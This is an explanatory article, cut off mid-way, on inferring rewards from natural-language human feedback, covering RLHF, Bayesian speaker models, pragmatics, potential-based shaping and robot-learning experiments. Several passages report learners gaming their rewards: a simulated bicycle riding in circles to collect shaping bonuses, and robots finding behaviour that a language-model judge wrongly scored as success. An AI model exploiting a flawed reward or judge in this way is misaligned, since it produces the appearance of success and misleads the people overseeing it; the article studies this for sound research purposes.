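# Inferring rewards from natural-language human feedback, and how imprecise speech and cultural differences complicate it

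## Why it is hard to turn human words into a reward

Inferring rewards from natural-language feedback means working out what a person wants from what they say to an AI system, and expressing it in a form the system can learn from. It draws on machine learning and on pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people mean more than they literally say.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number (the reward) for what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and a policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most researchers never have to ask where the reward function comes from, because they work on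 standard benchmarks that supply one. Anyone building a system for a real job has to supply their own, and a poorly chosen reward function trains the system to do the wrong thing very well.

For many tasks, nobody can write down a rule for the reward, such as how many points a chat assistant should earn for an accurate answer or lose for a condescending one. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides this method into three steps. First, people give feedback on samples of the system's output. Developers then train a reward model, which predicts how good people would judge an output to be. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. By 2023 this had become the main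 way of adapting large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, before release.

### Comparisons and sentences

Feedback in the first step most often takes the form of a comparison: a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. Developers like comparisons because nobody has to interpret them. *MAVRL* (2026), a paper on combining several types of feedback, describes the standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing output A over output B depends on the rewards r of the two:

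P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the choices people made.

A comparison carries very little information, however. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) explain in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one part. Even with perfect answers and perfectly chosen questions, singling out one of a thousand candidate reward functions takes ten comparisons. A comparison also doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one option. In an example from Casper and colleagues, actions of type A are always worth 1 to an evaluator. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this in only 40% of examples and scores the rest as 0. Type A wins 60% of the comparisons, although type B averages 4 even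 with the evaluator's errors.

A sentence can carry far more information. If someone says that a summary is mostly accurate but misses the main character's motivation, they have identified what is wrong and where to fix it. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this advantage. In one of its examples, a learner must find a hidden solution of L steps, with k possibilities for each step, and receives feedback after every attempt. The paper measures difficulty as, roughly, the longest sequence of attempts in which the reward of each attempt is still uncertain given the feedback on earlier ones. The right-hand column below shows this difficulty for k = 10 and L = 5, ignoring constant factors.

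| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows at most as | With k = 10, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | k^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | k × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full correct solution | a constant | 1 |

The result concerns a learner that already understands what it hears. Xu and colleagues assume that the learner can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with a piece of feedback, and that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other. A person who praises every attempt out of kindness breaks the second assumption if the learner takes praise at face value. The baseline is also a right-or-wrong reward, so the table doesn't measure how many comparisons would provide as much information as one sentence.

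Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off between how rich a type of feedback is and how efficiently developers can use it. They class this as a fundamental limitation, which better engineering within the method will not remove. In their clearest case, language, a person can convey a lot in each evaluation and so reduce ambiguity. But capturing that information in a reward model is "a challenging inverse learning problem", and imprecise speech and cross-cultural differences in language use make it considerably harder. They name six earlier works that might help: Fu and colleagues (2019), Goyal and colleagues (2019), Sumers and colleagues (2021), Zhou and Small (2021), Lin and colleagues (2022) and Yu and colleagues (2023). The settings of these works include a video game, simulated houses and flight booking. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet applied these techniques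 to large language models. Their passage is one short paragraph in a long survey and cites no study of imprecision or culture, so it is better read as describing a problem than as measuring its size.

### The problem as an equation

The problem is "inverse" because the natural order of events runs the other way. A person has preferences, finds herself in a situation and says something. The system hears the words and has to reason backwards. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence, gives the form of the reasoning:

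P(w | u, c) ∝ P(u | w, c) P(w)

Here u is the utterance, one piece of free-form language from a person, and c is the context, meaning what the system just did, what else it could have done, and what came earlier in the conversation. The feature weights, w, measure how much the person values each feature of an outcome. In the simplest version, the reward of an action is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) also uses this version.

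P(w), the prior, is the probability the system assigns to preferences w before the person speaks. Leaving out c assumes that the situation alone gives no information about her preferences. P(u | w, c) is the speaker model, an assumption about which words a person with given preferences would choose in a given situation. P(w | u, c) is the updated probability of w after she speaks. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The system computes the right-hand side for every candidate w, then scales the results to add up to 1.

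Take a household robot that has just cleaned a kitchen both fast and quietly. Its owner says "that was quick". She cares about either speed or quiet, and the robot starts out thinking the two equally likely. Suppose she is a direct speaker, who would say this with probability 0.6 if she cared about speed and 0.1 if she cared about quiet. Then

P(speed | "that was quick") = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86

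Suppose instead that she says something pleasant after any job, and would say this with probability 0.4 if she cared about speed and 0.3 if she cared about quiet. The same calculation now gives a 0.57 probability that she cares about speed, barely better than a coin toss, even though only the speaker model has changed.

If the remarks are independent, the robot needs seven from the pleasant speaker to become as sure as one from the direct speaker would make it. If it mistakes the pleasant speaker for a direct one, then after one remark it will be 86% confident in a conclusion that is right 57% of the time. Such a mismatch between the speaker model and how people really speak is called misspecification.

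The robot could also treat the speaker's type as unknown. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe listeners who infer both the message, w, and the type of speaker, s, from an utterance, u, using P(w, s | u) ∝ P(u | w, s) P(s) P(w). With even odds on the two types, the answer for speed is 0.71. The odds on the type don't change, because both types are equally likely overall to make this remark after this job. The robot would learn more about its owner's type from what she says after a slow, noisy job.

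### Why the evidence fits many reward functions

The same backward reasoning applies to behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning works back from what someone does to the reward function that would explain it, and it has a well-known weakness: several reward functions usually explain the behaviour equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far the ambiguity goes for demonstrations and comparisons when the data are unlimited. Multiplying every reward by 2 changes nothing that an expert would do. Neither does a subtler operation called potential shaping. Attach any number Φ(s) to each state s of the world, and for every move from s to s′ add

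γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the factor by which the system discounts the future. Whatever the system gains by entering a state it gives back on leaving, once the discount is taken into account, so the best course of action stays the same. No number of demonstrations by a perfect expert can separate the original reward function from the altered one.

This ambiguity often does not matter. Skalse and colleagues propose testing whether every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. If the only aim is a policy that is optimal in one fixed environment, for example, doubling all the rewards is harmless. The cleaning robot shows when ambiguity does matter. If its owner keeps running a fast, quiet robot, "she wants speed" and "she wants quiet" both fit her behavior. This is harmless until someone fits a new brush that is faster and much louder.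 The two reward functions then favor opposite choices, and the earlier evidence is not enough to tell which is right.

Speech helps here, since she can say which she cares about. But speech has its own identifiability problem, which is easy to confuse with noise. The pleasant speaker's 0.4 and 0.3 are noisy evidence, and the robot can overcome noise by hearing more remarks. If the figures were 0.35 and 0.35 for this remark, and equal to each other for every other remark she might make, the robot would stay at even odds no matter how long it listened. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still describes inverse reinforcement learning as underspecified, and treats a correct model of the human as instrumental in finding the right reward function.

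### Feedback as a noisy choice

If everything turns on a model of the human, it would be convenient to have one model for all kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues offer one under the name reward-rational choice. They treat whatever the person does as picking an option o from a set of options. A second ingredient, the grounding function ψ, translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score what a robot does but cannot score a sentence or a press of the off switch. The person then picks options in proportion to how well the corresponding behaviour scores:

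P(o | w) = exp(β × R(ψ(o))) / Σ exp(β × R(ψ(o′)))

R is the reward function with weights w, the sum runs over all the options o′ she could have picked, and β measures how reliably she picks the best one. If two options' rewards differ by 1, she chooses the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3.

For a comparison, the options are the two outputs on the screen, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry when β is 1. For a demonstration, they are all the courses of action she might have shown. Switching the robot off is a choice between "off" and leaving it alone, so it implies that she judged stopping better than whatever the robot was about to do. Praise and blame are harder to interpret. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations, and they read a punishment as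 a preference for the behaviour the person had expected. The kitchen remark "that was quick" is hard to interpret for the same reason, because it may reflect how slow the last robot was more than what the owner values.

For language, the options are the instructions the person could have given, and each instruction stands for all the courses of action consistent with it, which are treated as equally likely. Jeon and colleagues use "Do not go into the water" to show why the options matter. A robot could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stand still. The robot should therefore infer that the speaker wants it to go somewhere without entering the water.

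The scheme lets a robot combine different kinds of feedback. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function, the robot multiplies their probabilities, so a correction, a comparison and a sentence all help it estimate the same w. But the robot also needs to know the set of options the person chose from, which nobody observes outside the simplest cases. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may get this set wrong, and that with a wrong model of the human it may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. The risk is acute for speech, because the set contains everything the person might have said instead. The formula also assumes that people choose their words only for the behaviour those words will bring about, so it can't account for someone who says "that was quick" to be nice.

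### "Some of the cookies"

Linguists and psychologists had been building models of this kind for ordinary conversation. The best known is the Rational Speech Acts model, which builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming she is trying to be helpful. The model has three layers. The first is a literal listener, which interprets words by their conventional meaning. The second is a speaker, who chooses her words based on how the literal listener would interpret them. The third is a pragmatic listener, which also takes into account why the speaker chose those words over others.

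Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, works through the standard example. There are four cookies, and before the speaker says anything, Alex is equally likely to have eaten any number of them, from none to all. The speaker can say that Alex ate none, some or all of the cookies.

The literal listener hears "some" and rules out only zero, since someone who ate all four did eat some. He gives one, two, three and four a probability of 0.25 each. If he had heard "all", he would have given four a probability of 1.

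The speaker knows how many cookies are gone, and picks each utterance u for a meaning m with probability

P(u | m) ∝ exp(α × (ln P_literal(m | u) − cost(u)))

so she favours words that lead the literal listener to the truth and cost little effort to say. The number α plays the role that β played above. Set it to 1 and the cost to zero, and the probabilities become simply proportional to the literal listener's belief in the right answer. If Alex ate all four, "all" scores 1 and "some" scores 0.25, so she says "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2. If Alex ate one, two or three, "some" is the only true thing she can say.

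The pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to infer the number of cookies from the speaker's word. On hearing "some", he gives one, two and three a weight of 1 each and four a weight of 0.2. Scaled to sum to 1, these weights become probabilities of about 0.31 for each of the first three numbers and 0.06 for four. He therefore concludes "some but not all", even though "some" does not literally rule out all. With α at 2, which represents a more careful speaker, the probability of four falls to about 0.02.

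Prior beliefs can overturn the inference. If he knows Alex's appetite and starts with probability 0.8 on four cookies and 0.05 on each other number, the same speaker model leaves him at 0.52 for all four after hearing "some". The inference also depends on what else the speaker could have said. Suppose she can also say "one", "two" or "three", meaning exactly that many, with no penalty for using them. She then has a more precise option than "some" for every number and uses "some" with probability 0.2 in each case. A pragmatic listener who starts with equal probabilities therefore stays at 0.25 for each number, and "some" no longer implies "not all", even though its literal meaning is unchanged. Similarly, in experiments that Degen reviews, people find "some" a less natural description of small sets when number words are available.

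The same reasoning becomes reward inference when the listener infers the weights w instead of the number of cookies. After a kitchen job that was both fast and quiet, an owner who cared about quiet could have said "that was quiet". She did not, so a robot that reasons like the pragmatic listener takes the omission as evidence that she cares about speed. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) makes the reverse connection, describing how people interpret one another in conversation as everyday inverse reinforcement learning.

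Jeon and colleagues call their treatment of language equivalent to this model. The layers match, but the speakers have different goals. The speaker in this model chooses words that give the listener true beliefs, while theirs chooses words that get good behaviour from the robot. Sumers and colleagues make this change explicit by replacing informativeness with the listener's reward. An instruction can achieve one goal without the other. For example, "Start with the hall" may get exactly the right behaviour today but teach the robot nothing about what to do tomorrow.

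In one experiment that Goodman and Frank describe, participants divided $100 in bets among the objects a speaker might have meant, and the model closely predicted the average bets. But most of the later tests concern listeners, and the model captures what listeners assume about speakers, perhaps optimistically. Goodman and Frank treat how rational speakers really are as a separate question, given plenty of evidence that they are egocentric, error-prone and attached to their own habits of phrasing. This is a problem for reward inference, which depends on an accurate model of how people actually speak. The computation also becomes impractical as the number of possible utterances grows, and free-form speech allows an unlimited number.

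### Five ways of being imprecise

"Imprecision in human speech" covers several different things, and a listener needs different information to cope with each.

Degree words such as "tall" or "quieter" are vague because they leave a threshold open. If the owner asks for a quieter robot, it is unclear whether a reduction of two decibels is enough. Goodman and Frank explain how a listener can settle on a threshold by weighing how informative the statement would be against how likely it is to be true. "Bob is tall" would be very informative if "tall" meant over eight feet, but it would almost never be true, so the listener settles on a lower threshold that still makes the sentence informative.

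Sometimes it is unclear what a word refers to. In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) use a scene with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who may use only one word says "blue". A literal listener considers the two blue objects equally likely. A pragmatic listener favours the square, by 0.6 to 0.4, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which would have identified it for certain. In feedback to a machine, the unclear word is often "that", which in "that was quick" could mean the whole job or just the last corner.

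Scope depends on how the parts of a sentence combine. "Every room wasn't clean" can mean that no room was clean, or that at least one was not. The words are precise on either reading, but in the first the speaker is criticizing the whole job, and in the second only part of it.

People also leave out instructions that no human helper would need. Someone who says "vacuum the hall" doesn't add "and don't knock over the vase". A system that assumes people don't care about anything they don't mention would give the vase a weight of zero in the reward it infers.

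Finally, speakers who are being polite or exaggerating do not mean their words at face value. Someone who says her kettle cost $1,000 is probably complaining about the price. In Goodman and Frank's account, the listener considers that she may be conveying her feelings rather than a figure, and concludes that she is because no ordinary kettle costs that much. They also note that a speaker who wants to be kind as well as informative will sound polite, as the pleasant owner in the kitchen does. The owner's words are clear and even true, so a better grasp of their literal meaning would not help the robot, which needs to know what she was trying to do by saying them.

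### Where culture comes in

The phrase "cultural differences" tends to combine three effects that enter the equation in different places. First, culture can change what words mean. Two communities may share a word for "quick" but set the threshold at different speeds, or one may hear a hint of carelessness in it. This affects the literal listener at the base of the speaker model P(u | w, c). Second, culture can change speaking habits, such as how often people praise, how openly they complain and what they consider rude to say aloud. These habits also belong to the speaker model, where they affect the speaker's aims and the alternative utterances available to her. Third, culture can change the preferences themselves, which belong to the prior P(w).

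The kitchen example shows why differences in politeness should be kept separate from differences in preferences. Suppose the direct speaker comes from a place where four people in five care more about quiet than speed. Her "that was quick" raises the probability that she cares more about speed from 0.2 to 0.6. The same remark from the pleasant speaker, who starts at even odds, raises it from 0.5 to 0.57. The two estimates are almost the same after one remark, but they need different corrections. A second "that was quick" should raise the estimate to 0.9 for the direct speaker but only to 0.64 for the pleasant one. A developer who corrects for politeness when the difference is in preferences will make the robot ignore people who mean what they say.

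A community whose members seldom mention noise may not mind it, or may think it impolite to bring up. This is another identifiability problem, because the words alone are consistent with both explanations. Telling them apart requires another kind of evidence, such as what people choose when they can pick a quiet machine without asking for it.

Ordinary reward modelling does not try to make this distinction. Casper and colleagues report that in several large projects, evaluators agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. They add that current techniques treat the remaining disagreement as noise, so the majority wins when preferences differ. Who is in the majority depends on whom the developer hires. OpenAI reported that roughly half of the evaluators on one project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, which is not a cross-section of the people who would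 use its models.

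## Commands turned into rewards in a video game and in simulated houses

The earliest works on Casper and colleagues' list use commands such as "climb down the ladder" or "go to the fruit bowl". In the video game, the system already gets a reward for finishing the task, and the commands only help it learn faster. In the simulated houses, it gets no task reward, so the commands have to define the task. A misunderstood command therefore slows training in the game, but in the houses it makes the robot pursue the wrong goal.

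### Extra reward for following instructions

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses rooms full of ladders, ropes and skulls to collect keys. The game gives no points until the player reaches the first key, so a system that learns by trial and error has almost nothing to learn from. Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017), in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a standard algorithm for more than 200 million frames, and it scored 0. They then added a list of English instructions and a second network that detected from the screen whether the player had completed the current one. Each completion earned a small bonus. The instructed system scored 3,500 after 60 million frames. The best entry on a public leaderboard had scored 2,500, though without instructions.

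Kaplan and colleagues wrote those instructions themselves, from a fixed list. For *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) sought free-form instructions from ordinary people by showing paid workers 2,708 three-second clips of the game and asking what they would tell a friend to make the friend play that way. This produced 6,870 usable descriptions, some misspelled ("climbling down the ladder"). Goyal and colleagues threw out any worker's set that contained generic remarks such as "Good game!" That was sensible for their purpose, but much of the feedback people give is praise of this kind, and the cleaned data contain almost none of it.

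Their network, LEARN, estimates whether an instruction fits what the player has been doing. It represents play as an action-frequency vector, which lists the fraction of time steps spent on each of the game's 18 actions. If a player moves left in six steps out of ten, jumps left in three and does nothing in one, the vector holds 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and fifteen zeros.

For training, Goyal and colleagues paired vectors from random stretches of play with the workers' descriptions of that play. They made mismatched pairs by swapping in a random description or a random vector. They then trained LEARN on 160,000 pairs to output the probability that a vector and an instruction are related, and validated it on another 40,000 pairs from different rooms.

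When the system plays, LEARN computes the vector f from all its actions so far and scores the fit with the instruction:

Φ(f) = P(related) − P(unrelated)

The score runs from −1 to 1. The extra reward at step t is the change in this score, with the new value discounted by γ:

R_lang = γΦ(f_t) − Φ(f_{t−1})

The system receives extra reward when its latest action makes its play fit the instruction better, and a penalty when the fit gets worse. This reward or penalty is multiplied by a weight and added to the game's own reward.

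Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN on 15 tasks, each with a fixed start and a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal. They collected three descriptions of each task and trained ten times on each description, for 500,000 steps each time. The same algorithm completed an average of 903 episodes with the task reward alone and 1,529 with language added. That is 69% more, although they report an improvement of 60%. Learning with language was significantly faster on 11 tasks, slower on one, and no different on three.

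The weak cases show how LEARN handles imprecise speech. One task required going left under some skulls and then down a ladder. Two workers mentioned the ladder, but the third wrote only "move to the left and go under the skulls". With the first two descriptions, the language reward correlated weakly and positively with use of the "down" action (0.16 and 0.36). With the third, the correlation was strongly negative (−0.63). LEARN thus penalised the system for taking a step the worker had merely left out, and the advantage over the baseline disappeared.

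On the one task where language slowed learning, a description began "Jump once". The reward barely correlated with jumping (0.07) but correlated strongly with moving left (0.51). Goyal and colleagues suspect this is because players usually jump while moving, and people use the same word for jumping straight up, left or right.

Action frequencies also leave out the order of events and everything on the screen, so a system that relies on them cannot relate "go towards the ladder" to the ladder's location. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) replaced the frequencies with 15 video frames from each clip. On the same tasks, the new system completed about 1,760 episodes, compared with about 1,500 for LEARN.

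### Why a misread instruction leaves the goal alone

LEARN rewards changes in the score rather than the score itself. This is the potential shaping described earlier, which comes from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Reward shaping adds rewards to a task's existing reward so that a system learns faster, but without this method it can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, recounts an experiment with a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded the system for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles because it collected the reward on part of every lap.

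A game with two states can show both the problem and its solution. The player is either on a platform or on a ladder. From the platform, she can stay put or step onto the ladder. From the ladder, she can step back or grab a key, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, fetching the key from the platform is worth 0.9, because the reward comes one step later.

Suppose the instruction is "go to the ladder" and the system gets a plain bonus of 0.8 each time it arrives there. Fetching the key is now worth 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. But stepping on and off the ladder forever earns 0.8 on every second move, which adds up to 0.8 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.2, so the best policy never fetches the key.

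If the ladder has a potential Φ of 0.8, and the platform and the end of the game have a potential of 0, stepping onto the ladder earns a reward of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.72. Stepping back one move later earns −0.8, which discounts to −0.72, so the round trip earns nothing.

The same cancellation happens on any path. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, … s_T, the extra rewards add up to

Σ γ^t (γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

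because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the path ends where the potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the path never ends, since γ^T shrinks to nothing. This remainder depends on where the system started and not on anything it did afterwards. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

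The last column of this table shows what happens if the system misreads the instruction and gives the 0.8 to the platform instead of the ladder.

| Plan, starting on the platform | Task reward only | Plain bonus for the ladder | Potential on the ladder | Potential on the platform (misread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Step on and off the ladder for ever | 0 | 4.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
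| Stay on the platform | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

The misreading lowers every total by 0.8, so fetching the key still earns the highest total, by 0.9. But it slows learning, because the first step towards the key now loses reward. This is how LEARN could do worse than the baseline on one task even though the best policy stayed the same. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its estimates of how good each state is. An instruction therefore acts as an initial guess that the learner can revise with experience.

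The guarantee holds for episodes of finite length only if every final state has a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) points out. Otherwise the leftover term rewards some endings more than others. LEARN's potential also depends on past actions rather than the state of the game, but Goyal and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the action counts are treated as part of the state. Ng and colleagues showed that any added reward not based on a potential, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, can change the best policy in some environment.

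The same guarantee is also a drawback for inferring what people want, because a correct reading of a command can't change the best policy either. Suppose someone says "jump over the skull" because she doesn't want the skull touched, but the game gives the same reward either way. Once the shaped system has fully learned the game, her wish makes no difference to which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues listed potential shaping among the changes to a reward function that an expert's behaviour can never reveal, and LEARN adds everything it takes from language as potential shaping. This is a good way to learn faster from a reward somebody has already written down, but it can't supply a missing one.

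### Commands that define the task

In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) used language-conditioned reward learning, which trains a reward function from commands paired with demonstrations. The tasks took place in simulated houses, where a robot had to find places or move objects. A template generated the commands, which all had the form "go to X" or "move X to Y". For each training task, the system received ten demonstrations, which Fu and colleagues computed rather than recorded from people.

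The reward network takes in a command and the robot's view in four directions, with every object already labelled by type, and outputs a number. Training uses inverse reinforcement learning, on the assumption that the demonstrator chooses paths in proportion to exp(total reward). This is Jeon and colleagues' formula with β at 1 and whole paths as the options. Each round of training goes as follows:

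1. Pick a task, with its command and demonstrations.
2. Use a full map of the house to compute how a robot would behave under the current reward function.
3. Compare how often this robot and the demonstrator take each action in each place.
4. Raise the reward where the demonstrator went more often, and lower it where the robot did.

A single network serves all the tasks, so it can only fit the demonstrations by using the command to work out which object matters.

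Fu and colleagues argue that a learned reward should transfer better to new houses than a policy trained to turn commands directly into movements. For "go to the fruit bowl", the reward function only has to recognise a fruit bowl, while a policy has to produce a route to it, which is different in every house. They tested this on 1,413 tasks in 76 houses, keeping some tasks and some whole houses out of training. The cloned policy in the table learned by copying the best action at every point.

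| Success rate (%) | Training tasks | New tasks, familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Reward learned from demonstrations | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Reward network trained on the true rewards | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

In new houses, the robot succeeded four times as often with the learned reward as with the cloned policy. But this result depends on the robot having a complete map and computing the best route exactly. When Fu and colleagues instead used ordinary reinforcement learning with the learned reward, the success rate in new houses fell to 8.0%, no better than with the cloned policy.

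Much of this drop comes from the difficulty of finding a distant goal by chance, since even the network trained on the true rewards reached only 9.2%. Adding a potential computed from the true best routes raised that network to 57.5% but raised the one trained on the learned reward only to 14.9%, so the learned reward also has faults. Fu and colleagues suspect that it contains small random bumps, which an exact planner can ignore but which mislead a learner that has not yet found the large reward at the goal. The experiment is good evidence that the meaning of a command transfers better than a route does, but much weaker evidence that a robot could use such a reward in a house nobody has mapped.

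A common error was to reward the robot for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down. Some commands were also ambiguous. One house had two beds, and the robot could not ask which one "the bed" meant.

### Instructions written by people

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, Zhou and Small (2021) dropped both the templates and the exact planner. They used Room-to-Room, a collection of 7,189 routes through 90 real buildings. People had written three instructions for each route, averaging 29 words each.

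Their method is adversarial, meaning that it trains two networks against each other. The policy tries to move as the experts do. The discriminator tries to tell the experts' moves from the policy's, and estimates the probability that a move came from an expert as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s, u))

Here π is the probability that the policy would take action a in state s, given the instruction u. The discriminator learns the score f, which has two parts:

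f = g(s, a, u) + γh(s′, u) − h(s, u)

The policy trains on the function g as its reward. The terms with h form a potential difference, so they can absorb patterns that help identify experts but don't affect which policy is best. Goyal and colleagues add a potential to speed up learning, whereas Zhou and Small, following an earlier adversarial method, use one to keep these patterns out of the reward.

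This alone did little. In new buildings the policy stopped within three metres of the target 30.8% of the time, compared with 30.0% for a policy that only copied the experts. Most of the improvement came from a goal generator, a network that takes a route and writes an instruction for it. Zhou and Small observe that people can describe the same route in many ways and that each description reflects its writer's habits, so the generator includes a random element that varies the wording. The generator resembles a speaker model, except that it starts from a route rather than a preference. Zhou and Small use it only to make more training data.

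The generator wrote two extra instructions for every expert route. It also wrote instructions to fit the routes the policy had taken, so that a walk to the wrong room became a correct example of some other instruction, and it supplied new instructions for the policy to practise on. Together, these additions raised success from 44.9% to 53.0% in familiar buildings and from 30.8% to 35.7% in new ones. Zhou and Small's adaptation of Fu and colleagues' method, without the exact planner, reached 35.9% in familiar buildings and 21.6% in new ones.

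In one test, they used generated instructions only for the policy's own routes, and success in familiar buildings dropped to 42.7%, below the version with no generator. This put all the generated instructions among the discriminator's examples of good behaviour, so it learned to give high rewards for the generator's style of writing, whatever the policy did. Adding generated instructions to the bad examples as well raised success to 50.4%.

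The generator also let the system practise in a new building without human instructions. A policy with no goal wandered through the building, the generator described 15,000 of its walks, and the system trained on the results. Success in new buildings then reached 49.1%. This training requires access to the building beforehand, so 35.7% is the fairer figure for a robot entering a building for the first time.

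Reward inference is easier than usual with these commands because they spell out the goal. An instruction like "go to the red door" describes it almost completely. The speaker model therefore matters little in P(w | u, c), because speakers name the goal they want. The Room-to-Room instructions are longer and harder to parse, but they too state where to go. Nobody in these experiments hints, flatters, or complains about the last attempt. The workers were describing behaviour they had just watched, at a researcher's request, and had no wishes of their own to convey. Later work on flight booking also criticises command-based methods for inferring rewards only from actions.

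### Progress judged by pretrained models

Goyal and colleagues had to collect thousands of descriptions of a single game, but developers can now use a large pretrained model to judge how a task is going. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. Most of them take the goal as a sentence. Some methods instead have a language model write the reward as code.

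Müller and Kudenko continue the line of work that began with LEARN. They show a small vision-language model two camera images and a one-sentence goal, and ask which image is closer to the goal. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the answers and use its scores as a potential. Across seven simulated robot tasks, the vision-language model was right only 48% to 75% of the time, and on four of the tasks it chose the second image at least 80% of the time. The potential still sped up learning compared with the task reward alone, though only slightly where the answers were no better than chance. An earlier method, which adds scores of this kind directly to the task reward, hindered learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

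They also tested essentially the case in the last column of the table above. For the door-opening task, they replaced the model with a program that always gave the wrong answer. The system learned more slowly at first but still learned to open the door.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the same guarantee. It uses a language model to split a task into subtasks and define a measure of progress for each, and the combined measure acts as the potential.

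Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, deliberately give up the guarantee. They asked pretrained models which of two half-finished attempts at a household or science task had got further, and the models were right 92.5% of the time on average. They turned such judgements into potentials and used them to train language-model agents. These agents had higher success rates than agents trained on final outcomes alone in all six comparisons, by 5.1 percentage points on average.

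However, Zhao and colleagues discount future rewards by γρ, where ρ is a number below 1, while the potential differences still use γ. The terms in the middle no longer cancel, so the system gets lasting credit for progress along the way, but it can also get lasting credit for a mistake. In the two-state game with the misread instruction, setting ρ to 0.5 makes fetching the key worth −0.35 and staying on the platform worth about −0.15, so the best policy is to stay there. They report no failure of this kind, and their judges were fairly accurate, but they acknowledge that their objective is not the classical policy-invariant one.

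A potential preserves the best behaviour under a task reward, so it offers no safeguard when there is no task reward. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that uses video of a robot to estimate its progress towards a goal stated in plain English. That estimate is the robot's only reward. Robots starting from random behaviour learned 24 of 40 tasks this way. They learned fewer than ten when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro were the judge, because they quickly found behaviour that the judge wrongly scored as success. *TOPReward* (2026) requires no reward training and uses the probability that a pretrained model assigns to the instruction having been completed as the reward. According to *Yuheng* (2026), many models that judge progress lack a clear standard for what counts as a milestone in an unfamiliar task, and those trained only on successful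 demonstrations are too optimistic about attempts that have stalled.

Better judges still need complete commands. Zhang and colleagues warn that language can leave out the physical details of progress, especially in long tasks. In a simulated kitchen, Müller and Kudenko had to edit two of the task descriptions before asking the model to judge them, adding details that someone standing in the kitchen would probably have left out. They specified in one that the light switch was on the panel above the stove, and in the other that the burner was the top left one.

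## Free-form feedback in an object-collecting game

People who have just watched a learner at work seldom give only commands. They may praise it, complain, point out what it should have done, or explain what they like. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) set out to infer a reward function from any of these. (Casper and colleagues date the work to 2021, when it was published at a conference.) The teachers could type whatever they wanted, and the researchers kept all of it, whereas Goyal and colleagues had discarded remarks like "Good game!"

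### The game

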